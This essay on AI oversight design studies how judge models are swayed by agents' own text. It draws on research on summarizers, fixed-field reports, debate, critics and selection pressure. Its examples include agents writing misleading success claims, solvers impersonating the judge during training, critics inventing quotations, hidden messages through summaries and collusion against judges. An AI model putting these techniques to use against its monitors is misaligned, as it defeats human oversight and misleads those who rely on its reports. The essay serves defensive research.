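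Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether this kind of information changes verdicts. Three models labelled 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, first with no information about consequences and then with each of three statements added. The statements said that low scores would lead to retraining, that they would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The models made 18,240 judgments in total.

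The largest highlighted effect came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when it had no information about consequences, but 23.3% when it expected high scores to lead to a wide release. One might expect the prospect of a wide release to make a judge stricter.

Most of the effects were smaller. On the two safety benchmarks, the judges became more lenient in 46 of 72 comparisons and stricter in 16, with no change in the other ten. The average shift towards leniency was about 2.7 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other. The version without consequences had no extra sentence in their place, so part of the effect may come from adding any important-sounding remark about an evaluation. That would explain why threats and rewards pushed the verdicts in the same direction.

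Gupta and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-R1 did not mention the consequences in any of 4,560 reasoning traces. If so, nobody could detect this leniency by reading the judge's reasoning. But they searched for keywords that included the ordinary words "production" and "consequence", and it is odd that thousands of discussions of harmful requests contained neither. A fault in the search seems at least as likely as a bias that never shows in the reasoning.

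The overseer can remove statements about what a rejection would mean for the agent. The judge rarely needs them, so removing them is worthwhile even if they would sway it only slightly. The overseer should keep everything about what the action would do to customers, along with any effects the action itself has on the agent. For example, the judge needs to know if the script gives the agent new access rights.

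### Withholding the whole rollout

An overseer can avoid simulated text altogether by returning to foresight evaluation and showing the judge only the script and some facts about the two servers. The overseer would still need to clean up the script's comments, file names and printed messages.

The judge loses any real information the world model would have added, as well as its preview of the later deletion. Losing the preview matters less if the overseer will judge the deletion separately, and more if the first script already does irreversible damage.

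### Summaries and the model that writes them

A summary could preserve the important facts from a long rollout without the agent's wording. But the summarizer has to read the rollout, so it is exposed to that wording. If it accepts the agent's claim "Migration verified", the judge may read the claim as a neutral statement, with no sign that it came from the agent.

The closest measurements come from research on how arguments pass from one model to another. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), Qwen3-32B persuaded a version of the model Hunyuan 54.2% of the time when it addressed Hunyuan directly, but 19.6% of the time when Llama-3-8B restated the argument. With a different original speaker but the same intermediary and listener, the rate rose slightly with restatement, from 63.9% to 65.5%. So a restatement can remove most of an argument's persuasive effect or none of it. Llama-3-8B's restatements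 were meant to persuade, which a summary shouldn't be. A neutral summary might well weaken the argument more, but it could also weaken the evidence.

Summarizing the evidence instead of the agent's prose looks more promising. When Khalifa and colleagues replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, invented progress in the agent's reasoning raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 points with the screenshots. GPT-4o was still misled, but the descriptions may have made it easier to notice that the reasoning conflicted with the facts.

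Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that decides is an established idea in computer security. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it as a defence against instructions hidden in emails and web pages. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send or delete anything. A privileged model has the tools but never sees the text. It refers to the quarantined model's answers by label, much as a program refers to values by variable name. Willison later described a stricter pattern in which a model reads each file and returns only a yes or no on whether the file is relevant.

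CaMeL, a 2025 defence that builds on this pattern, responds to a weakness in it. In an example Willison quotes from the CaMeL paper, the quarantined model has to find a document's name and a client's email address so that the assistant can send the client the document. Planted text can't give the assistant a new task, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so that the document goes to the wrong person. A summarizer in an overseer can fail in the same way. Although it can't approve the migration itself, it can report that the names match when they don't.

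The form of the summary determines how easily someone could catch that error. Free prose makes it easiest for the summarizer to repeat the agent's framing, and a reader can check it only by going back to the rollout. Quotations are easier to check, because a simple program can confirm that each one appears in the rollout and show which entry it came from. This prevents invented evidence, but an accurate quotation such as "All checks passed" can still mislead. To avoid that, the overseer would have to exclude entries the agent wrote, including the script's output. The summarizer could also still leave out the most important quotation.

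### Six fields and 4,096 reports

Fixed fields restrict the summary further, because the summarizer must answer a set list of questions by choosing from a few allowed values. The table shows six questions for the migration, the four values allowed for each, and the answers a careful reader of the rollout would give.

| Question | Allowed values | Answer from the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new database hold every record? | Yes, no, conflicting evidence, not shown | Yes |
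| Do names and addresses match the originals? | Yes, no, conflicting evidence, not shown | Not shown |
| Does the website work with the new database? | Yes, no, conflicting evidence, not shown | Not shown |
| Does a complete copy of the old database remain? | Yes, no, conflicting evidence, not shown | No |
| How soon could the company undo the change? | Within an hour, within a day, later, never | Never |
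| What is the best evidence for these answers? | The overseer's own check, the world model, the agent's text, none | The world model |

The value "not shown" matters here because the status report never mentioned names, and a judge could easily overlook that omission. A judge that reads "not shown" next to the question about names and "never" next to the question about undoing the change has a clear reason to send the script back.

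The number of possible reports is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁶ = 4,096 = 2¹²,

so one report carries at most 12 bits of information. That is few enough to try every report on the judge before using it. A model could work through them quickly, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about 68 hours. Developers could then look for verdicts that make no sense, such as an approval when the names don't match and no old copy remains. They could even save all 4,096 verdicts in a table and use the table as the judge. No choice of words by the agent would change a verdict in that table.

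This protects only against misreading a report, and the report itself may be false. If the summarizer reads "All checks passed" and answers that the names match when they don't, the judge will read the report correctly and still approve the migration. Fixed fields move the problem from the judge to the summarizer. That is still an improvement, because whether the names match has a definite answer that someone can check, whereas whether the migration is a good idea depends on many things.

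A program should therefore fill in as many fields as possible. It can compare names in a sandbox and look for a backup without reading the agent's prose. If a model has to fill in a field, the overseer can require it to cite an entry for each value and reject citations to the agent's own text.

It may also help to ask the judge one question at a time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tests whether models judge a rule differently when it appears within a full set of rules than when it appears alone. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes involved style rules, such as being warm or concise, so the effect may be weaker for factual questions about a database.

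A hidden message can be as short as one bit. In the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the summary only had to convey whether to accept or reject. A field for the summarizer's overall impression could have carried that bit, so each field should have an answer that somebody could verify. The judge also should not remember earlier reports, because nine in a row can carry 108 bits, which allows far too many combinations for anyone to test.

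Fields also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. If nobody had included a question about names, the report on the migration would have looked much better. An extra field for anything unusual could flag such cases for a person to review, although the summarizer might leave it blank.

### Low-bandwidth overseers

The idea of protecting a judge by limiting what it can read goes back to Christiano's work on security amplification. The aim was to make it much harder to find an input that makes a judge behave badly, without knowing beforehand what such inputs look like. He suggested dividing an input among many readers so that none would see the whole. A phrase that would disable a reader might then never reach anyone intact, and a misleading argument would have to pass a separate check of each step. Christiano later concluded that this method couldn't work on its own.

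*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) explains how the idea fits into Christiano's larger plan, in which an overseer solves hard problems by handing parts of them to many copies of itself. If one copy reads something that corrupts it, it can corrupt the others. Saunders contrasts a high-bandwidth overseer, which can read whatever it has time for, with a low-bandwidth overseer, which accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Because that set is finite, a lookup table could in principle replace the low-bandwidth overseer.

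Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words already allow 10⁸ combinations. The five words of "Migration verified. Record counts match." come from a set of 10²⁰, about halfway between the two guesses on a logarithmic scale. The set of 4,096 reports is more than 20,000 times smaller than the one Christiano considered probably safe. If these intuitions are roughly right, even a very short status report in free prose may allow too many possible inputs, but a fixed form can keep the number comfortably small.

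Saunders acknowledges that people know many things they can't break down into small steps, and that a low-bandwidth overseer can't use that knowledge. A translator who sees only fragments of a text will translate it badly, and a database engineer who sees six fields can't notice that the script just looks wrong. Overseers who each read only a small part may also miss an attack that is visible only when the parts are combined. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's plan after working out how much it relied on low-bandwidth oversight.

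An overseer's task is easier than the one in that plan. It only has to decide whether one script may run, rather than solve every problem through a narrow channel, and it can refuse when the form doesn't fit. It could also leave the misleading text in and have an opposing speaker answer it.

For the migration, the overseer's best choice is probably to fill in the six fields from its own checks and show them to the judge along with the script, after removing the script's comments and printed messages. An experienced judge can spot suspicious code in the script, and the fields supply facts that the judge can't get from the code. If the overseer can't run its own checks, a reasonable second choice is to show the commands and system responses without the agent's claims. How much information is worth withholding also depends on how strongly the overseer selects plans for their scores.

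| What the judge reads | How the agent's text can still mislead | What the judge loses | What the judge learns about the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rollout | Through the reasoning, the printed message and the status report | Nothing | Nothing, and "All checks passed" suggests that they are fine |
| The rollout without reasoning traces | Through the printed message and the status report | The purpose of some commands, and any stated bad intentions | The same |
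| The rollout without claims of success | Through the choice of commands | Honest admissions, unless the overseer passes them on as bare facts | That nobody compared them, if the judge notices |
| The rollout without the verdict's effects on the agent | Through everything except appeals to those effects | Very little | The same as from the full rollout |
| The script and facts about the servers, with no rollout | Through comments and messages in the script | The preview of the deletion, and anything the world model would have added | That they are at risk, if the facts include the text setting |
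| A summary in free prose | Through the summarizer, which may repeat the agent's framing | Details, and often the source of each claim | Whatever the summarizer chooses to mention |
| Quotations checked against the rollout | Through accurate quotations of the agent's own messages | Context, and anything left unquoted | Nothing, since no entry mentions them |
| Six fields filled in by a summarizer | Through false values | Anything without a field | "Not shown", if the summarizer is careful |
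| Six fields filled in from the overseer's own checks | Hardly at all, if the checks ignore the agent's text | Anything without a field | That they don't match |

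## Adding critics and debate

An overseer can have a second model, called a critic, answer the agent's text instead of hiding that text from the judge. In the database migration, the critic could point out that a matching record count doesn't show whether the names survived. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who is usually weaker than either of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

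Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone. The agent's status report is a form of consultancy, because the agent that wrote the script also reports "Migration verified" and nobody contradicts it. Some experiments make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer, which is closer to an agent's situation.

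Persuasive text can still sway the judge when critics or debate are added. A model also writes the critic's objections, and it may have been trained with rewards for winning. The critic has to read what it criticizes, so a statement like "All checks passed" may mislead the critic too. The experiments below test these dangers on answers to factual, coding, logic and mathematics questions, and none of them includes a simulated future.

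### One adviser or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about Covid-19 before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides and cited sources. In another 448, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

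Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Even so, a lone consultant often changed people's answers, for better or worse. Judges who began with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when the consultant argued against it, and those who began with the wrong answer switched 74.7% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. People were somewhat better at following good advice than at resisting bad advice.

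AI judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Without special instructions, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the claims correctly after a debate, about as many as the people did. It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it personas modelled on the participants and told the debaters about those personas. They also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

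### Which extra text helped

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the migration, because its judges had to decide whether another model's work was correct. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle. A critic read the solution and declared whether it agreed before seeing any argument from the proposer. The two then exchanged arguments, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Hidden tests or the correct grid showed who was right.

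Compared with open consultancy, debate cut the judge's error rate from 19.5% to 12.1% for Qwen3.5-35B, from 19.2% to 8.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 30.3% to 19.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two weaker judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, improved by about one point, which could be chance. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions, which is what an overseer needs most. For Qwen3.5-35B, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 16.0% of all cases to 8.7%. But only about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so even with a critic this judge accepted roughly a third of the wrong ones.

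Elasky and colleagues also compared verdicts on the same problems before and after the judge read more text. In one comparison, the judge first read only the solution, then also the proposer's defence, with no critic involved. In the other, the judge first read the solution and the critic's opening statement, then also the later arguments from both sides.

| Judge | Proposer's defence added: verdicts changed to reject / to accept | Change in error rate | Later arguments added: verdicts changed to reject / to accept | Change in error rate |
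|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 / 23 | −5.0 points | 1 / 0 | −0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 / 39 | −6.7 points | 4 / 3 | −0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | 47 / 41 | +1.1 points | 39 / 24 | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57 / 58 | −2.1 points | 14 / 22 | +0.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 / 126 | −2.0 points | 28 / 104 | −0.2 points |

The first two judges saw about 120 puzzles each, and the other three saw nearly 1,000 programming problems each. Overall, the proposer's defence changed about 15% of the verdicts, more often towards acceptance than rejection.

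With the defence, Opus 4.5's error rate fell by 6.7 points, but wrongly accepted solutions rose from 16.0% of all cases to 27.7%. The overall rate fell only because the judge almost stopped rejecting correct solutions once it had an explanation of why they worked. This is worse for an overseer whose main job is to stop bad migrations. A status report could have the same effect, helping the overseer recognize good work but also making it more likely to approve bad work.

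The later arguments changed only about 7.5% of the verdicts, and Qwen3-4B accounted for more than half of those changes. It reversed 132 verdicts, mostly to acceptance, but its error rate barely changed. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement, so an overseer making a single decision has little reason to run a long debate.

### Why some judges gained nothing

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

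The second condition failed badly with gpt-oss-20B. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% in a full debate. In one case, the critic warned that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table showing the program handling zero as a special case, which the code did not do, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Claude Opus labelled these transcripts and no person checked its labels, but the drop seems too large to be the result of labelling errors.

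A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds a mathematics setting and instead describes the condition as a level of capability that the judge has to reach. Five pairs of models are too few to decide between these explanations. Debate also seems to help less when the judge is strong. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with a judge as large as the critic, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 on the main accuracy measure, because the larger judge did well without help. A critic may be most useful to a judge that can follow an objection but would not have produced it alone.

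The critics made mistakes too, mostly by failing to object. Depending on the pair of models, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all cases and objected to a correct one in 1% to 11%. In at least 85% of the wrong endorsements that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing, checking the work against the proposer's own rule or approach without going back to the problem itself. In the migration, such a critic would see that the agent had counted records, count them again, and agree that the migration was fine. The agent's choice of what to count would be enough to mislead the critic, without any flattery or hidden instruction.

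### People and panels as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate improved people's judgments more consistently than models' judgments. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each of 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

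Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The gain after debate is statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, in which case the gain would be 15 more correct answers. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

The AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The title is therefore a bit too sweeping, but an overseer can't assume its AI judge will benefit. When the researchers instructed Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about the topic, debate mostly strengthened that belief. The accuracy of judges with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

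These results seem to conflict with those on Covid-19, where AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and less when the judge would have to change an existing belief. Most of their AI judges probably knew the facts already, whereas the Covid debaters could cite sources. If this is right, a critic that has looked at the new server's text setting should help more than one that only argues well.

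Debaters' beliefs may also matter. In an earlier 2025 study by Carro and others that used subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. That would favour an honest critic over a lying agent, but an agent that believes its migration worked would have the same advantage. The study also found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, which is why the newer debates had both sides write at the same time.

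Carro and colleagues also tested panels. The majority vote of people's separate answers was 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, the best result for human judges. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people discussed the debate and 62.2% afterward.

Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. All of these panels included judges with an induced false belief, so scores near 50% are partly by design. In panels of seven copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their view 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct view only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the corresponding rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3%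 to 64.3%. These mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference in any arrangement.

For the migration, this suggests using a few different models as judges and counting their votes without letting them discuss the case, because seven copies of one model would probably all overlook the same missing check.

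### What critics learn when they train

Training lets both the agent and the critic learn what sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve problems against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, and its reward in that role was the share of votes against.

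Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. One of its tricks was to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained some impersonation 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did later. This is much like a script that prints "All checks passed", since in both cases the party being judged supplies a verdict.

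With a critic, the solver didn't develop this habit, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. This gain of about two points is modest. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy holding steady after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

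The critic, however, learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every case. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even within the limit, the critic sometimes used bold type and emphatic language. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded only for rejections.

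Adding a rebuttal from the solver helped the weakened judge but not the normal one. A longer exchange may therefore be somewhat useful when the judge can't work through the problem alone, although Elasky and colleagues found it had almost no use outside training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) had similarly mixed results in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Their solver also became more accurate at mathematics when it trained in debates before a weaker judge. But the critic learned to attack everything harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and denounce it in the second. The solver had already mastered most of these problems before the researchers restricted its reasoning, so its improvement may be weak evidence about harder tasks.

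A solver can improve even while the judge gets worse, because a correct solution can still earn more than an incorrect one when the critic lowers both scores. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They keep only the solver after training, so they accept that the critic may lie.

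Wrong rejections matter more when an overseer is deciding whether to run a real script, because its verdict determines whether the script runs. A critic does damage if it persuades the judge to reject a good migration. People will also soon work around an overseer that rejects most good plans.

When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, it learned to do so accurately, but when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved slowly. A critic can recognize a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge, so there is reason to have it propose a check as well as an argument.

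It isn't clear whether the critic needs to train alongside the agent. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics were no better than no critic. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who picked the best of many attempts without any training. Adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimizing the critic added little.

### Protocols in which the judge reads very little

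In theory, a judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. If two models dispute a calculation of 1,000 steps, they can first agree on which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. After ten halvings, only one step is left for the judge to check. A 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *Debate is efficient with your time*, studies "debate query complexity", which concerns how many questions a human judge must answer.

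The narrowing fails if the honest side can't find the error. A dishonest debater can build an argument so large and tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, is meant to deal with it. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. The estimator has to give sensible probabilities, but it doesn't have to locate the flaw.

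Suppose the agent is the prover and claims that the migration preserves every customer's name. The estimator assigns a 99% probability to the claim that John Smith's name survives and 5% to the same claim about José García. The agent gains nothing by disputing the first figure. If it disputes the second, the judge looks up José García's name on a test copy of the new server and finds a question mark in it, without reading any of the agent's prose.

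The guarantees behind such protocols depend on the judge answering these final questions correctly, or at least making mistakes that no debater can predict. Random mistakes are manageable. If the judge errs at random on 1% of questions and has to answer ten, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and repeating the questions can reduce it. Systematic mistakes are worse, because a debater can steer the debate towards them. If the judge errs on only 1% of questions, but all of them are about text settings, a debater who knows this could win every debate. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

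Debate also assumes that both models are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Debate that works in theory may also fail in real training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they describe as the first complete version of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still present the result as a study of misaligned incentives.

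### A critic for the database migration

The critic should start with the company's request, the script with the agent's messages removed, and facts from the two servers. It should write down its concerns before it sees the rollout. Otherwise it will probably begin with the number of records, as the agent did.

The evidence for this order is indirect. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics took a position before the proposer had defended its work, and those first statements produced nearly all of the benefit. But nobody compared these critics with ones who had read the defence first. Some critics also adopted the proposer's framing from the solution alone, and the script could have the same effect, so holding back the rollout should make the critic more independent but not immune to framing.

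The critic still needs to see the rollout eventually, or it won't know about the later deletion. The overseer can then show it the rollout without the claims of success and let it add new concerns. If the critic wants to withdraw an earlier concern, the overseer should keep a record of the original, because the critic may have found a good answer in the rollout or may have thought "1,204,118" was a better answer than it is.

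Each concern should come with a test that could prove it wrong, as Elasky and colleagues recommend. For example:

> The new server's text setting may not support accented letters. You could check this by copying the records of ten customers with accented names to a test server and comparing them with the originals.

The overseer runs the test and gives the judge both the concern and the result. If the names come back full of question marks, the judge can see the problem without relying on the critic's argument. If they come back intact, the overseer can drop the concern, so a critic gains little by inventing one. If there is no test copy, the overseer can use the world model to predict how those ten names would look, but should label the result as a prediction.

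Some objections can't be tested. For example, the critic might argue that the company should keep the old database for a month in case of problems nobody has thought of. That is good advice, and the judge should hear it, but a short statement is enough. The agent can reply if it has a new fact, ideally one the overseer can also check.

The critic should preferably run on a different model from the agent, since two copies of the same model are more likely to share a blind spot or to cooperate. It also has to be good enough to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing this beforehand on a small set of cases with known answers, to see whether the critic spots errors that the judge misses alone and whether the judge actually checks the critic's claims. A company with records of a few dozen old migrations, including some that went wrong, could run this test before the critic reviews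 a live one.

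## Limiting how strongly actions are selected for the judge's score

Suppose a judge passes only 2% of bad migration plans, and the overseer acts on a plan that passes. The judge will almost certainly stop a single bad plan. But if the agent submits fifty, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

An overseer takes this risk when it runs the highest-scoring of several plans, trains an agent on the scores, or, less obviously, sends a rejected plan back for revision until the judge approves.

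### The best of a hundred plans

A simple model shows how much of a winning score is real. Let the judge's score for a plan be

score = V + W,

where V is the plan's value and W is the sway. Suppose that V and W are independent across the agent's plans, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. V has variance 1 and W has variance s², so s measures how much plans differ in sway compared with how much they differ in value. The score then has variance 1 + s².

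Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of n plans has an expected score of m√(1 + s²). With independent normal variables, a high score divides on average in proportion to the two variances, so a share of 1/(1 + s²) is value and the rest is sway. This gives

expected value = m/√(1 + s²)

expected sway = m·s²/√(1 + s²).

For n = 100, m is about 2.51:

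| s | Expected value of the chosen plan | Expected sway of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Randomly picked plans have an average sway of zero, so a test on ordinary rollouts could make this judge look fine. With s = 1, about 2% of all plans have a sway above 2, compared with about 38% of the winning plans.

Selection still helps in this model, since the winner is always better on average than a random plan, but trusting the winner's score is dangerous. At s = 2, the winner's average score is 5.61, but its average true value is only 1.12. An overseer that knew s could correct for this by dividing every score by 1 + s², and could then see that a high-scoring plan isn't good enough to justify deleting a database.

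The same formula shows when it pays to withhold text from the judge. Suppose that removing the agent's claims lowers the variance of sway by r, but the judge also loses information, which adds independent noise with variance q. The expected value becomes

m/√(1 + s² − r + q),

which is an improvement if q is less than r. With s = 2 and r = 3, adding noise of variance 1 raises the expected value from 1.12 to 1.45, while adding noise of variance 3.5 lowers it to 1.07. There is some reason to withhold text even when r and q are equal, because an agent can learn to write more persuasively but can't control random noise. It can still learn to leave flaws where the judge no longer looks, however, so the noise may not stay random for long.

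### When a few plans have enormous sway

Extreme sway is very rare if sway is normally distributed. It is more common if the distribution is heavy-tailed, because the probability of extreme values then falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves how heavy tails affect selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

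They consider an overseer that accepts only plans scoring above some threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. If sway is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of an accepted plan falls back to that of a random plan, because an extremely high score most likely comes from an extremely persuasive report attached to an ordinary plan. If sway is independent of value and has a light enough tail, and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit.

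In an invented example, one plan in a thousand contains wording that raises its score by a huge amount, and this amount varies so much that it outweighs any difference in value. The other plans have no sway. The table compares the winner's expected value in this example with its expected value in the earlier model at s = 1.

| Number of candidates | Normal sway, s = 1 | Rare but enormous sway |
|---|---|---|
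| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The second judge looks clearly better with ten candidate plans but is useless with ten thousand, because at least one plan will almost certainly contain the wording and be selected.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two small reward models for chatbots. The scores mostly appeared close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found strings that scored only modestly higher, and the language model would almost never produce them. These results are reassuring, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, and the models scored chat replies rather than rollouts.

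Light tails don't help much if sway depends on value. In an example from the same paper, a judge is exactly right about plans more than one standard deviation from the average and makes large but unbiased errors about the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre plans, because only those can be overrated. The result could be worse if bad plans tend to have more sway, perhaps because they have more faults to explain away. In the normal model with s = 2 and a correlation of −0.6 between value and sway, the highest-scoring of a hundred plans has an expected value of −0.31, so the overseer would do better to choose at random. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, and they suspect that such a dependence explains why true quality nevertheless fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments by Gao and others.

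### How training increases sway

The spread of sway across plans changes as an agent trains. If a few plans contain a reassuring phrase and score well because of it, training makes the phrase more common, and plans start to differ more in sway. Once every plan contains the phrase, the differences shrink again. But by then the average sway is no longer zero, so every plan gets a bonus, and an approval threshold that was strict is now easy to pass.

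In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems, with a model judge's verdict as the only reward. The judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but also accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase with no solution after it.

A flaw like this can grow only if the model produces the worthless answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues define exposure as the rate at which the model produces such an answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If 2% of answers have a certain form and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, about three of the 256 answers in each training step receive an undeserved reward. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 such forms at different rates in the model's earlier training. The model later exploited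 its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. The first form to take over was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

The result is limited because the model almost never produced these answers without planting, and none of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. But agents already write phrases like "All checks passed" all the time, so such a phrase would have high exposure from the start.

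Judges that were more accurate on ordinary answers weren't necessarily harder to exploit. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three hard-problem runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3%, was exploited in one. No run on easy problems led to exploitation. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, so it gets a large share of the credit. Training is therefore most likely to corrupt the judge's verdicts on difficult migrations, where an overseer most needs them to be reliable.

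### Turner's argument against aiming at a grader

None of this requires an agent that wants to fool anyone, but in 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that some designs would produce one. He considered an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. If training makes the actor want high evaluations, the actor has as much reason to look for plans that the grader overrates as for good plans. Turner compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, and who therefore gains by finding ways to dupe her.

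An actor can exploit a grader without tampering with anything, even if the grader is hypothetical. If a plan's grade is whatever Albert Einstein would give it after some thought, the actor can search for a plan that would mislead Einstein. Giving the grader more time and ability wouldn't solve the problem. Turner imagined enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years on each plan, and argued that some of the astronomical number of possible plans would impair them and make them return a huge number. He was about 90% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a comparably capable actor, even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

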